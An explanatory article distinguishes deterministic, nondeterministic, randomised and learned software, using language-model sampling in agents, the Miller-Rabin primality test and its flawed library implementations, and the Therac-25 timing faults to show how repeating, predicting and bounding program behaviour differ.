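# Deterministic, nondeterministic, randomised and learned software, and what the differences mean for predicting and limiting AI agents

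## Deterministic, nondeterministic, randomised and learned programs

In computer science, a program is *deterministic* if the same complete input and the same starting state always lead to the same output. A calculator, for example, gives 12 for 3 × 4 every time. A *nondeterministic* program has points at which it may take any of several next steps, and its description does not specify which one it will take or how often it will take each. A *randomised* program draws random numbers on purpose, so its possible outcomes have known probabilities. A *learned* program, or learned model, works by means of numbers that a training procedure fitted to data, rather than by rules that a person wrote.

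Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are learned programs that read a text and continue it. Companies now often run them as *agents*. The model chooses an action, such as a database query or an edit to a file, receives the result, and then chooses the next action. Such an agent can combine all four kinds of program. The learned model scores possible continuations, a randomised step usually picks one, the database may be nondeterministic, serving several users in an order that nobody specified, and deterministic code connects the parts. Working out what the agent will do, or what it cannot do, requires examining each part separately, because a method that works for one often fails for another.

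### What one step returns

The kinds of program are easiest to tell apart by looking at a single step, which starts from a state, meaning everything the machine holds at that moment. In *Nondeterministic Machines*, the computer scientist Robert Floyd (1989) describes a deterministic program as a mathematical function, which gives each state at most one next state, and a nondeterministic program as a relation, which may give a state several.

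A deterministic step, then, returns one next state:

```
x ← x + 1
y ← 2 × x
```

If x starts as 3, x always ends as 4 and y as 8. *Deterministic v Stochastic Behaviour of Software* (Ladkin, Thimbleby and Thomas, 2024) uses the first of these lines to define deterministic execution, on the condition that every variable the line does not mention keeps its value. If another process could change y during the step in an unspecified way, the state after the step would not be determined.

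A nondeterministic step returns a set of allowed next states:

```
either x ← 1
or     x ← 2
```

Few working programs contain such a line, but many behave as if they did, because parts of them run at the same time. *Five Kinds of Nondeterminism* (2025), an essay in the Computer Things newsletter, gives an example with two threads, which are sequences of instructions that run alongside each other. One thread starts from x = 1 and adds 1 three times, while the other copies x into y. Depending on when the copy happens, y ends as 1, 2, 3 or 4.

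A randomised step returns a probability distribution over next states:

```
r ← a random number between 0 and 1
if r < 0.5 then x ← 1 else x ← 2
```

The possible results are 1 and 2, as in the either/or program, but each now has probability one half, so we can calculate that ten runs will all give 1 about once in a thousand attempts. We can't do this for the either/or program, which might give 1 for five years and then 2 on a busy day. People who write formal specifications sometimes leave out probabilities on purpose. In an example from Computer Things, a program that crashes once in a thousand runs is specified as "either return a or crash", because the specifier wants to know whether the rest of the system can survive a crash at all.

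A learned step returns the value of a fitted function. Here is an invented spam filter:

```
score ← 1.9 × (count of "free") − 2.3 × (count of "meeting")
if score > 1 then x ← "spam" else x ← "not spam"
```

A programmer chose the form of this calculation, but a training procedure set the 1.9 and the 2.3 by adjusting them until the filter agreed with messages that people had already sorted. Once training ends, the filter is deterministic. "Learned" describes where a program's rule came from, so a learned program can also be deterministic, nondeterministic or randomised. Because this filter has only two such numbers, a reader can work out by hand what it will do to any message. A large language model has billions of such numbers, and nobody can point to one of them and name the requirement it implements.

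These labels also depend on where one draws the boundary of the program. The newsletter essay shows a Python function that sets the starting value of the random number generator to 3 and then generates a random number. Two calls both return 0.23796462709189137. The function is deterministic if the starting value counts as part of the input, and random if it is left out. Ladkin and colleagues describe a similar shift in the programming language C. Its standard leaves the effect of some statements to the compiler, the program that translates C into machine instructions, so the effect of the same text is open under the standard but settled once somebody picks a compiler.

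### Two exact senses of "nondeterministic"

Nondeterminism is an older idea than the electronic computer. Apt and Olderog (2022), in *Nondeterminism and Guarded Commands*, trace it to Alan Turing's original article on his machines, which mentions "choice machines" that stop at certain points until an outside operator makes an arbitrary choice. Turing then considered only deterministic machines. Nondeterminism later returned in two forms with almost opposite requirements.

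Theorists were the first to study nondeterminism. In 1959 Michael Rabin and Dana Scott described an automaton, a simple machine that reads a word one letter at a time, with several possible next states at each letter. Their machine accepts a word if at least one sequence of choices ends in an accepting state, even if all the others fail. Suppose a machine whose only memory is a stack has to recognise even-length palindromes, such as *abba*. It can store letters during the first half and compare them during the second, but nothing in the word marks the middle. A nondeterministic machine may switch from storing to comparing at any point, and it accepts *abba* because switching after the second letter works. No deterministic machine with a single stack can recognise these palindromes.

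Floyd carried the same idea into programming in 1967. He added an instruction, choice(t), that assigns some whole number from 1 to t, and labelled every end point of a program as a success or a failure. To place eight queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another, the program goes through the eight columns, sets the row of each queen to choice(8), and fails if an earlier queen attacks the new one. There are 8⁸, or about 16.8 million, ways to make the eight choices, and those that end in success are exactly the solutions to the puzzle. This kind of nondeterminism is a compact way to write down a search. Floyd also showed how to mechanically turn such a program into an ordinary one that tries a choice, backs up if it fails, and tries the next. NIST, the US standards agency, defines a nondeterministic algorithm as one that always takes the right or best step, and adds that it is not random.

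Engineers needed something else. Dijkstra (1975), in *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs*, proposed a notation in which each instruction carries a condition, its guard, and the machine may execute any instruction whose guard is true. Dijkstra's smallest example sets m to the larger of x and y:

```
if x ≥ y → m := x
 ▯ y ≥ x → m := y
fi
```

When x and y are equal, both guards are true and nothing determines which line runs, but both give the right m. Dijkstra's rule for such a construct is that at least one guard must be true, and every instruction whose guard is true must lead to an acceptable result. For the maximum, this means that m must equal x or y and be at least as large as each. Setting m to x achieves that exactly when x ≥ y, so x ≥ y is the guard for that instruction. Another of Dijkstra's programs finds a position at which a list of values reaches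 its maximum. If the maximum occurs twice, either position is acceptable, so even the final answer can vary.

Misra (2003), in *Demonic Nondeterminacy*, recalls thinking this a needless complication, a feature "for which there is no demand", until lectures by Tony Hoare on communicating processes changed his mind. A process that waits for messages from several others can't control which message arrives first, so its programmer has to make it work whichever one does. Misra calls the theorist's choice angelic, because it amounts to clairvoyance, and Dijkstra's demonic, because the programmer must assume the worst choice at every point. *Teaching Nondeterminism Through Programming* (Alexandron, Armoni and colleagues, 2016) describes the theorist's sense as existential (*some* path succeeds) and the engineer's as universal (*all* paths are good). A program with a million possible paths, one of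 which ends in disaster, still succeeds in the theorist's sense but is wrong by Dijkstra's standard.

People who say "AI is non-deterministic" usually mean that a chatbot gave two different answers to the same question. This matches neither technical sense of the word. A chatbot has no mechanism that discards its wrong answers so that only the right ones count, and nobody has shown that every answer it might give is acceptable. Both technical senses also leave out probabilities, which a language model does have. "Randomised" is closer, but there is a large difference. The designer of a randomised algorithm can usually work out how likely it is to give a wrong result. Anyone with access to a language model's scores can compute how likely the next word is, but that is different from the probability that the answer is correct.

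### How a language model picks a word

A language model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Producing one token takes two operations, and most of the confusion about randomness in AI comes from treating them as a single operation. First, a fixed function, the learned part, scores every token in the vocabulary. Then the decoder, a separate and much simpler piece of code, picks a token based on those scores.

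*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) works through a toy example of a customer-support agent whose vocabulary has only four tokens, each the name of an action. Real vocabularies have tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. The model condenses the text so far, "refund order please", into a list of two numbers, (1.0, 0.5), and scores each token by comparing this list with the token's stored list. For `lookup_order`, the stored list is (2.0, 1.0), so the score is 2.0 × 1.0 + 1.0 × 0.5 = 2.5. The model calculates the other three scores the same way, with a small fixed correction to one of them. None of these steps is random, so the same text and stored numbers give the same scores, provided the arithmetic runs under the same conditions.

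To turn scores into probabilities, the decoder applies a formula called softmax. If zᵢ is the score of token i and T is the *temperature*, the probability of token i is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / [exp(z₁ / T) + exp(z₂ / T) + … ]

where the sum in the brackets runs over the whole vocabulary. A low temperature exaggerates the differences between scores and a high one flattens them:

| Token | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
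|---|---|---|---|---|
| `lookup_order` | 2.5 | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| `escalate_case` | 1.35 | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| `ask_clarify` | 1.0 | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| `deny_request` | −1.0 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

The decoder then lays the probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1, draws a random number in that range and picks the token whose segment contains the number. Suppose the draw is 0.75. At T = 1, `lookup_order` covers the segment from 0 to 0.637 and `escalate_case` covers the segment from 0.637 to 0.839, so the agent escalates the case. With the same scores and the same draw, the agent looks up the order at T = 0.5, because 0.75 then falls within the `lookup_order` segment, and picks `ask_clarify` at T = 2.

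At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the highest-scoring token instead, and the decoder draws no random number. (Identical requests to a commercial service can still return different answers at temperature zero because of how the servers do arithmetic.) Calling the model itself random is imprecise, since the same model can run with or without the random draw.

Even the draw is rarely random in a strict sense. It usually comes from a pseudo-random number generator, a deterministic program that turns a starting value, the *seed*, into a long sequence of numbers with no apparent pattern. The same seed gives the same sequence and therefore the same draws. Hydari and Iqbal provide a script that loads two copies of GPT-2, a small, old language model, gives both the same seed and samples forty tokens from each. On an ordinary processor, with matching software versions,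 the two texts should be identical.

After picking each token, the decoder appends it to the text and repeats the procedure, so one different token changes the scores for everything that follows. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 9.5 × 10⁹³ different twenty-token continuations. Softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so all of these continuations are possible, though most are extremely unlikely. Some decoders keep only the fifty most likely tokens at each step, which still leaves around 10³⁴ continuations.

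Sirjani's *Taming the Power of Nondeterminism* proposes returning to the engineer's sense of "nondeterministic". Designers can treat an AI component as picking from a set of possible actions, and can add probabilities later as a refinement. This way of modelling is sound, and it is cautious because it assumes nothing about which action is likely. But a bare language model can output almost any text, and no designer can show that every text is acceptable. The approach becomes useful when something around the model restricts the set of possible actions, such as a program that accepts four named actions and rejects anything else.

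### The agent loop

A person reads a chatbot's output, but in an agent other software reads the output and acts on it. Hydari and Iqbal describe this process as a loop that begins with a *state*: the user's goal, the conversation so far, any stored or retrieved material, the available *tools* (programs or services the agent can call), and the condition of the outside world, such as the contents of a database. The model uses the state to produce an *output*, which is a sequence of tokens. Ordinary code parses the output into an *action*, such as a call to the order database. The tool carries out the action and returns an *observation*. The agent adds the observation to what it already holds, forming the *new state* from which the next round starts.

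A different token may change the wording of a chat reply, but in an agent's loop it can change what the agent does. In one of Hydari and Iqbal's examples, a database query selects only "active" customers in one run and both "active" and "pending" customers in another. The two queries differ by a few characters but return different lists, and every later step depends on which list was returned.

Sampling is only one of the places where two runs can part ways:

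| Where variation enters | Example | What would hold it still |
|---|---|---|
| Picking tokens | A random draw at a temperature above zero | The same model, text, settings and seed |
| Computing scores | A new model version, or a server that groups requests differently | Control over the servers, which customers of a hosted service seldom have |
| Assembling the text that the model reads | A search returns different documents | A saved copy of the full text |
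| Parsing and control code | A time-out triggers a second attempt | The same software versions and the same timing |
| Tools and the outside world | Somebody has edited a database row or a web page | Recorded or simulated tool results |

A seed controls only the top row, so a web page can still change. Hydari and Iqbal do not measure how much each layer contributes, but the shares must differ a good deal between a chatbot without tools and an agent that reads live web pages.

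### Repeating, predicting and bounding

People who ask whether a program is deterministic often want to know something more practical. They may want to know whether they can *repeat* a run exactly, *predict* the program's behaviour on a given input before running it (either exactly or as a probability), or *bound* its behaviour, which means giving a justified limit on what the program can do or how often it fails. Having one of these properties does not guarantee the others, as three familiar examples show.

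Nobody can repeat a throw of a die at will, but the result is predictable as a probability, one in six for each face. The results are also tightly bounded. A throw never gives a 7, and ten sixes in a row turn up about once in 60 million attempts.

The weather obeys fixed physical laws, but nobody can return the atmosphere to an earlier state and rerun it. Forecasters predict the weather well for a few days, then less well because small measurement errors grow. Rough bounds hold even where forecasts fail. For example, nobody can predict the exact temperature in London on a given day next July, but it will be below 60 °C.

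A seeded generator's output is easy to repeat but deliberately hard to predict. Ladkin and colleagues define such a generator as software whose output no available algorithm can predict except the generator itself, so the only way to find out what number seed 3 will give is to carry out the computation. The output is again easy to bound, since the Python function above always returns a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. A fully deterministic program can therefore be harder to predict than the weather, and the result of a die roll can have tighter limits than either even though nobody can replay the roll.

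Evidence about programs comes mainly from testing and verification. *Testing* means running a program on chosen inputs and checking the results. The *test profile* is the range of those inputs and how often each occurs. *Verification* means proving mathematically that a program meets a stated requirement on every input the proof covers. For example, testing Dijkstra's maximum program on pairs of random numbers with many decimal places may never hit the one case in which both guards are true, but the proof covers that case. However, the proof concerns the program as written, and Ladkin and colleagues point out that a real processor may have faults that no such proof takes into account.

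## A primality test: random choices with a proven limit on error

Cryptographic software often needs prime numbers hundreds of digits long, far too large to check by looking for divisors. It usually checks them with the Miller-Rabin test, a randomised program. The test can give a wrong answer, but a theorem limits how often it errs, whatever number it is given. Its users therefore have a firmer guarantee than the users of most deterministic software.

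### One round of the test

The test works with remainders. "Mod n" means the remainder after division by n. To test an odd number n greater than 1, the program does the following:

1. Halve n − 1 until the result is odd. Call the odd result d and the number of halvings e, so that n − 1 = 2ᵉ × d.
2. Draw a random number a, the *base*, from 1 to n − 1.
3. Compute aᵈ mod n, then square the result e − 1 times, taking the remainder each time. This gives a sequence of e numbers.
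4. If the sequence starts with 1, or contains n − 1 anywhere, answer "probably prime". Otherwise answer "composite".

Suppose n is 561 and the draw gives base 2. Since 560 = 16 × 35, d is 35 and e is 4. Dividing 2³⁵ by 561 leaves 263, and three squarings give the rest:

```
263² = 69,169 = 123 × 561 + 166
166² = 27,556 =  49 × 561 +  67
 67² =  4,489 =   8 × 561 +   1
```

The sequence 263, 166, 67, 1 doesn't start with 1 and doesn't contain 560, so 561 is composite.

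The step from 67 to 1 proves that 561 is not prime. If p is prime and x² leaves remainder 1 when divided by p, then p divides x² − 1, which equals (x − 1)(x + 1). A prime that divides a product must divide one of its factors, so the remainder x can only be 1 or p − 1. But 67 is neither 1 nor 560. Here the step also gives two factors of 561, since 66 shares the factor 33 with 561, 68 shares the factor 17, and 33 × 17 = 561.

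A prime always passes. If n is prime, then aⁿ⁻¹ mod n is 1 by Fermat's little theorem, so squaring the last number in the sequence must give 1, and the only numbers whose square is 1 modulo a prime n are 1 and n − 1. The test can therefore be wrong only when it answers "probably prime".

An older test checks only Fermat's condition. It works well on most numbers, but some composites, called Carmichael numbers, pass with every base that shares no factor with them. For example, 561 passes with 320 of the 560 bases, including 2. When a Carmichael number's prime factors are all large, nearly every base passes, so repeating the test hardly helps.

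### Why at most a quarter of the bases fail

The number 561 is 3 × 11 × 17, and a remainder mod 561 carries the same information as three remainders, mod 3, mod 11 and mod 17. If we write −1 for the largest remainder in each position (2, 10 and 16), then 1 becomes (1, 1, 1) and 560 becomes (−1, −1, −1). The number 67, which showed that 561 is composite, becomes (1, 1, −1). It squares to 1 because each of its parts does, but its signs are mixed. With a prime modulus there is only one remainder, so mixed signs are impossible.

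A base fails to expose a composite only if all its signs agree. For 561, 40 bases give a³⁵ equal to 1 or −1 modulo each of the prime factors 3, 11 and 17. These bases split evenly over the eight possible sign patterns, five to each. 561 passes the test only for bases with all plus signs or all minus signs, so ten bases, including 1, 50 and 560, fail to expose it, and the other 550 succeed.

This even split holds in general because remainders for different prime factors vary independently. A number with three or more distinct prime factors has at least eight patterns, of which two pass, so at most a quarter of the bases fail to expose it as composite. A number with two distinct prime factors has four patterns, of which two pass, but it is never a Carmichael number, so at least half of the bases break Fermat's condition. At most half of the remaining bases pass, so the limit is again a quarter.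 Powers of a single prime, such as 9 or 25, need a separate calculation, which gives the same limit.

*Prime and Prejudice* (Albrecht, Massimo and colleagues, 2018) gives a slightly tighter bound. For every odd composite n except 9, at most φ(n)/4 bases fail to show that n is composite, where φ(n) counts the numbers below n that share no factor with it. For 561 the bound is 80, and the actual number is ten.

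### Repeating the round

One round fails to detect a composite number with probability at most 1/4. If the program draws the base for each round independently, the probability that k rounds all fail is at most 4⁻ᵏ. For 20 rounds this is about 9 × 10⁻¹³, less than one in a trillion. Cryptographers often aim for an error bound of 2⁻⁸⁰, which takes 40 rounds.

The limit holds for every odd composite number, even one carefully chosen by an adversary, because the only probability in it comes from the program's own random draws. The guarantee therefore needs no test profile or other assumption about where the number came from. It does need the draws to be independent of each other and of the number. A program that tested 561 with base 50 twenty times would wrongly answer "probably prime" every time, and the nineteen repeats would add no evidence.

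The theorem says that a composite number passes the test with probability at most 4⁻²⁰. The probability that a number which passed is composite is different, because it also depends on which numbers are tested. If a hostile server sends only composites, every number that passes is composite.

For randomly chosen numbers, a different and much more flattering calculation applies. Most composites have far fewer than a quarter of their bases on their side, so a few rounds are enough. Albrecht and colleagues quote a formula for the probability that a random odd number of b binary digits is composite although t rounds have passed it:

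b^(3/2) × 2ᵗ × t^(−1/2) × 4^(2 − √(tb))

For three rounds and 2,048 digits, this comes to less than 1 in 10⁴⁰, while the limit for the worst composite is 1 in 64. The first figure is an average over inputs that nobody has tampered with, so a program can rely on it when it generates its own random candidates, but not when it receives a number from a stranger.

### When attackers know the bases

Software libraries have mixed up the two situations, and some have also dropped the randomness. Albrecht and colleagues examined widely used cryptographic and mathematical libraries and tried to construct composites that each would accept as prime. Some of the results:

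| Library | How it chose bases | Documented chance of accepting a composite | Highest chance achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL 1.1.1-pre6 | Random, with few rounds for large numbers | Below 2⁻⁸⁰ | 1/16 |
| GNU GMP 6.1.2 | A generator that always started in the same state | 4⁻ᵗ for t rounds | Certain, up to 15 rounds |
| JavaScript Big Number 1.4 | From a fixed list of primes | Below 2⁻ᵗ | Certain |
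| Bouncy Castle C# 1.8.2 | Random | At most 2⁻ᵗ | 4⁻ᵗ |

OpenSSL chose its bases at random, but it mistakenly set the number of rounds using the average error for random inputs. For two rounds, the theorem allows an error probability of up to 1/16, and an attacker can often try again. If an application silently rejects numbers that fail the test and waits for the next, an attacker has about a 96% chance of getting at least one bad number through in 50 attempts.

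The limit on error does not hold if the bases are predictable, as they were in GMP. Its pseudo-random generator started from the same state every time, so the bases depended only on the number being tested. An attacker could run the same test privately on one composite after another until one passed, and that composite would then pass on everyone else's machine. With random bases, 15 rounds would accept a given composite with a probability of at most about one in a billion, but the 1,024-bit composite that Albrecht and colleagues built passed GMP's test every time.

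A fixed list of bases is weaker still. For example, n = 2,047 is composite (23 × 89), and n − 1 is 2 × 1,023. Dividing 2¹¹, or 2,048, by 2,047 leaves remainder 1. Since 1,023 is a multiple of 11, 2¹⁰²³ also leaves remainder 1, so 2,047 passes with base 2. A program that always used base 2 would call it prime every time, whereas a random base reveals that it is composite about 88% of the time. Longer lists make such composites harder for an attacker to find, but not impossible. Cryptlib, LibTomCrypt, JavaScript Big Number and WolfSSL sampled from fixed lists of primes, and the researchers built composites that passed however many rounds the user asked for.

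These composites can make the Diffie-Hellman key exchange insecure. In this exchange, two parties use a public prime to agree on a secret key. If the number is actually composite and has suitable factors, an eavesdropper can break the problem into small pieces and recover the key. Telegram's messaging server, for example, sends supposed primes to users' devices, which have to check them. OpenSSL resisted this attack because it also required (p − 1)/2 to be prime, and the researchers could not build a composite p that passed both checks. They did build malicious parameters that Bouncy Castle and Botan accepted. The developers of socat, a data-transfer tool, had earlier admitted that a number built into their program was not prime and that they could not rule out that somebody had planted it.

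Making GMP's test repeatable therefore made it less safe. Fixing the seed helps developers reproduce bugs, but the error limit of 4⁻ᵏ applies only when an attacker cannot predict the bases, and a public seed makes them predictable. Several libraries changed their code after the disclosure, including WolfSSL, which switched to pseudo-random bases, and Botan, which added rounds and a second kind of test. GMP did not change. Massimo and Paterson's follow-up paper, *A Performant, Misuse-Resistant API for Primality Testing*, proposed a test whose guarantee covers all inputs. It takes only the number to be tested, so the caller does not have to choose how many rounds to run.

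Botan's addition makes its test a Baillie-PSW test, which combines a Miller-Rabin round on base 2 with a separate check, the Lucas test. It can run without random draws. Nobody has found a composite that passes it, or proved that none exists. Albrecht and colleagues still recommend it because it is efficient and conjectured to be robust for numbers of up to a few thousand binary digits. That is a reasonable engineering choice, though it relies on decades of failed searches for such a composite rather than on a proven error limit like the one for random bases.

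### Whether the randomness is necessary

Testing whether a number is prime doesn't require randomness. In 2002 Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena published the AKS test, which is deterministic, never errs, and runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. But the test is slow, and few people use it in practice.

Miller's own version of the test, from 1976, drew no random numbers either. It tried every small base in turn, and its correctness depended on the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, then a conjecture about how primes are distributed. Aaronson (2026) reported in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove that hypothesis in November 2026, so Miller's method is now a proven deterministic test as well. By a bound that Eric Bach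 worked out in 1990, it has to try bases up to 2(ln n)², or about four million bases for a 2,048-bit number. Forty random bases give an error below 2⁻⁸⁰, so software will probably keep using random bases.

Whether randomness is ever essential for speed is a harder question. Computer scientists study it by comparing two classes of yes-or-no problems. P contains the problems that a deterministic program can solve in polynomial time, and BPP contains those that a randomised program can solve in polynomial time with an error probability of at most one third on every input. The one third is arbitrary, because running the program several times and taking the majority answer reduces the error. If each run errs 30% of the time, the majority of 21 independent runs errs about 2.6% of the time.

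Most theorists expect that P = BPP, because short seeds might be able to replace true randomness. Suppose a generator could stretch a seed of 20 binary digits into a long sequence that no fast program could tell from true randomness. A deterministic program could then run the randomised one on all 1,048,576 seeds and take the majority answer. The open-problem page *p vs bpp* notes that P = BPP if and only if suitable generators exist. Russell Impagliazzo and Avi Wigderson showed in 1997 that P = BPP if certain problems solvable in exponential time are hard enough for circuits, but nobody has yet proved that they are.

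In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI proof of a related statement, L = BPL. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes L = BPL as one of the great conjectures of this kind "short of P=BPP". L and BPL limit a program's memory instead of its time. For an input of a million binary digits, the program may keep only a few counters of about 20 digits each. The theorem shows that, within that limit, a deterministic program can decide everything that a randomised one can. *Complexity and Lean* (2026), a post by the theorist Lance Fortnow on Computational Complexity, reports that OpenAI later released a version for the proof checker Lean. The result doesn't cover Miller-Rabin, which has to store numbers as long as the one it is testing.

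Whether P = BPP remains an open question. A standard example of a task with no known fast deterministic method is deciding whether a long algebraic formula, built from additions and multiplications, cancels out to zero. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) cites it as a problem with a fast randomised method. The method substitutes random numbers for the variables and computes the result, because a formula that isn't identically zero is rarely zero at a random point. For other tasks, deterministic methods have only recently become as fast as randomised ones. In November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song, using ideas generated by GPT-6.2 Astra, found a deterministic method that finds the network with the lowest total weight connecting a set of points, in time proportional to the size of the input. Until then, only a randomised method had been that fast (Aaronson,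 *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, 2026).

AKS and the old GMP test are both deterministic, but only AKS is safe against hostile input. AKS has a new proof that doesn't depend on random draws. The old GMP test kept the earlier procedure but removed the random draws that its proof depended on.

### What a language model lacks

A language model that samples its tokens is also a randomised program, and repeated samples from the same prompt can be independent. Asking it a question 21 times and taking the majority answer, as in the procedure for BPP, helps only if the right answer is the likelier one on that question. If the model errs 70% of the time on it, the majority is wrong about 97% of the time. This can happen even when the model has a good average over many questions, just as the Fermat test can fail on a Carmichael number despite its good record on ordinary numbers. An agent that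 repeats a whole task may likewise repeat its mistake.

For Miller-Rabin, a theorem rules out the bad case on every input, and that theorem requires an exact definition of a prime. "Deal with this customer's complaint" has no comparable definition. Even when a task is defined exactly, a proof needs some structure to work with, such as the sign patterns for 561. Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025) observes that, for the most part, we can understand neural networks only by looking at their inputs and outputs. Researchers have proved narrower limits for some networks, sometimes by deliberately adding random noise, but none of these limits gives a probability of a correct answer that holds for every question put to a chatbot.

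An agent can call a Miller-Rabin program as a tool. With 40 properly random rounds, the tool will accept a composite number as prime with probability at most 2⁻⁸⁰, whichever composite the agent sends. The theorem doesn't cover whether the agent copied the number correctly or what it does with the answer.

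## The Therac-25 radiation machine: faults that depend on timing

The Miller-Rabin test has a proven limit on error because the program draws its own random numbers, with known probabilities. When parts of a program run at the same time, the order of their steps also varies from run to run, but nobody knows how often each order will occur. Faults that appeared only when steps ran in certain orders contributed to the Therac-25 accidents, in which a computer-controlled radiation machine gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the accidents in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, using lawsuits and the records of US and Canadian regulators.

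### How fast typing led to an overdose

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) designed the Therac-25 to treat shallow tumours with electrons and deeper ones with X-rays. The machine produced X-rays by firing an electron beam at a target, using about 100 times the current needed for electron treatment. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each mode. The earlier Therac-20 had independent circuits that kept the beam off if something was wrong. In the Therac-25, AECL left most of that protection to software that a single programmer had developed.

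On 21 March 1986, an operator at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when the patient needed "e" for electrons. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and pressed return several times to keep the other values. The screen showed "beam ready". When she started the treatment, the machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and displayed a dose far below the one she had requested. Harmless stops were common, so she pressed the key to proceed. The patient had been prescribed 180 rads, but later simulations indicated a dose of 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second. The patient died five months later.

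The software ran several tasks side by side, which communicated through shared variables. One task read the prescription, set the beam accordingly and then spent about eight seconds setting magnets. It should have checked for edits throughout, but it cleared a flag too early and stopped checking after the first magnet. A separate task positioned the turntable and did act on the correction. An operator who finished editing within the eight seconds could therefore leave the beam set for X-rays and the turntable in the position for electrons. Programmers call this a *race condition*, meaning that the result depends on which of several concurrent steps happens first.

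AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day and could not reproduce the malfunction, and the centre put it back into service on 7 April. Four days later the same operator made the same correction, and a second patient received a fatal overdose. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked through her keystrokes with her until they found that the fault depended on how fast she typed. Hager had to practise before he could type fast enough to trigger it at will. The next day an AECL engineer could not reproduce it until Hager explained that he had to type quickly.

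The Therac-20 had the same fault. At a teaching centre in Chicago, its fuses and breakers might trip three times a week when a new class of students arrived, and then not at all for months. The students' unusual edits triggered the fault, and the protective circuits cut the power before the beam could come on.

The last overdose, in Yakima, Washington, came from a different timing fault. During set-up, the software added 1 to a variable on every pass through a routine, and it checked the turntable only if the variable was not zero. The variable occupied one byte, which holds values from 0 to 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass. The operator pressed "set" when the variable was zero, so the software skipped the check. A patient who should have received 86 rads got an estimated 8,000 to 10,000. Investigators never established what caused the other three overdoses.

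### Six orderings of four steps

A much smaller program has the same kind of fault. Two threads, A and B, each add 1 to a shared counter x, which starts at 0. The instruction looks like a single step, but the processor may carry it out as three:

```
read x into a private copy
add 1 to the copy
write the copy back to x
```

The middle step affects only the thread's own copy, so the result depends on the order of the two reads and two writes. Each thread reads before it writes, which leaves six orderings:

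| Order of steps | Final value of x |
|---|---|
| A reads, A writes, B reads, B writes | 2 |
| B reads, B writes, A reads, A writes | 2 |
| A reads, B reads, A writes, B writes | 1 |
| A reads, B reads, B writes, A writes | 1 |
| B reads, A reads, A writes, B writes | 1 |
| B reads, A reads, B writes, A writes | 1 |

If both threads read 0 before either writes, one addition is lost. The program is wrong by Dijkstra's standard, because an allowed choice leads to an unacceptable result.

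The number of possible orderings grows quickly with the number of steps. Two threads with m steps each can interleave in (2m)!/(m!)² ways, which is 20 for three steps each, 184,756 for ten and about 10²⁹ for fifty.

Four of the six orderings in the table lose an addition, but the program will usually fail far less often than two times in three, because on most machines one thread nearly always finishes before the other interferes. A thousand tests may well all give 2. If runs were independent and the probability of each ordering were fixed, a thousand passes would be good evidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. But the ordering depends on the processor, the other programs running and the timing of outside events, any of which can change after testing. The Chicago machine's failure rate also varied, depending on who was typing. The Tyler centre had treated more than 500 patients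 over two years before its first accident.

AECL's 1983 safety analysis nevertheless put the probability of "Computer selects wrong mode" at 4 × 10⁻⁹. The analysis left out programming errors, and Leveson and Turner found no justification for the number.

### Exploring every ordering

A *model checker* explores every possible ordering, so its result doesn't depend on how often each one occurs. It starts from the initial state, tries every step that any thread could take next, and records each state it reaches. When it reaches a state it has already recorded, it stops following that path.

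A state of the counter program consists of the value of x, each thread's position and any copy that a thread still has to write. The program can reach twelve states. In one, both threads have finished and x is 1, so the checker reports an error and prints the steps that led there. The programmer can then make the addition indivisible, so that no other thread can act between the read and the write. Only two orderings remain and both give 2, so the checker's search amounts to a proof that the result is always 2. The Therac-25's software lacked this protection, so one task could test a shared variable and another could change it before the first task's next step.

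Recording states saves a lot of work. Two threads with fifty steps each that share no data have about 10²⁹ orderings but only 51 × 51, or 2,601, combinations of positions. Shared data can greatly increase the number of states, since ten one-byte variables can hold about 10²⁴ combinations of values. A search that stops partway proves nothing about the states it has not reached.

Engineers therefore often check a simplified model of a design. Datadog's *How We Use Formal Modeling, Lightweight Simulations, and Chaos Testing* describes how the company did this for a new message-queuing service, checking the design's properties in every state the design permits. This checks only the model, and the finished code may differ from it. For example, somebody modelling the Therac-25 might have represented the Yakima variable as an ordinary whole number, which never returns to zero when we keep adding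 1. The checker would then have approved the design, even though the real software skipped the turntable check on every 256th pass.

After Yakima, the US Food and Drug Administration concluded that software alone could not ensure the machine's safety. AECL added a circuit that shut off the beam after a single pulse of excessive radiation, and another that checked the turntable independently. These limits hold for every ordering of the software's steps, including orderings nobody has thought of, provided the circuits work and don't depend on the same software. Leveson (2017) warns in *The Therac-25*, a thirty-year retrospective, that where engineers still use hardware backups, software often controls those too.

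### Replaying a failure from a seed

AECL's engineers could not reproduce the malfunction because it depended on the timing of keystrokes, which nobody had recorded. *Deterministic simulation testing* avoids this problem by using one seeded random number generator to control all timing.

The developers of FoundationDB, a database that runs on many machines at once, built it with such a simulator from the start. FoundationDB's *Simulation and Testing* explains that the simulator runs an entire cluster inside a single-threaded process, including disks that fill up, network delays and machines that crash and come back. One especially productive test cuts the network connections of a random group of machines one by one, then restores them in random order. The developers run tens of thousands of simulations a night and estimate that they have run the equivalent of a trillion processor-hours in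 total. According to a first-hand account quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2024), after a failure the team ran the simulation again with the same seed, and the same events followed in the same order. They could add logging and repeat the run as often as they liked.

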